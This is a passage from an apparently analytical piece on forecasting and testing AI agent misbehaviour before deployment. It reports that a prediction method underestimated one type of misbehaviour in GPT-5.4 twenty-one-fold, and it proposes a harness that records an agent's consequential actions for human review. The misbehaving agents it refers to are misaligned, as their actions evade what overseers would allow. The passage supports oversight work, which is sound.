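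Even so, for GPT-5.4 the method was no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. It also underestimated one type of misbehavior by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. An error that large would matter for a licensing rule, because a factor of ten can decide whether the agent may act alone. The main study also excluded Codex and looked at single replies, so it offers little direct evidence about long tasks with tools. Zhang and colleagues' runs were also short, limited to five minutes and 35 turns.

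A company can test a new agent in conditions closer to its own by giving it real tasks while the harness records each consequential action instead of carrying it out. People can then compare the proposed actions with what they would have allowed. The test stops being realistic once the agent needs the result of a withheld action, so it works better for the first consequential step of a task than for the tenth. Ruling out a rare failure would still take the thousands of clean trials described earlier.
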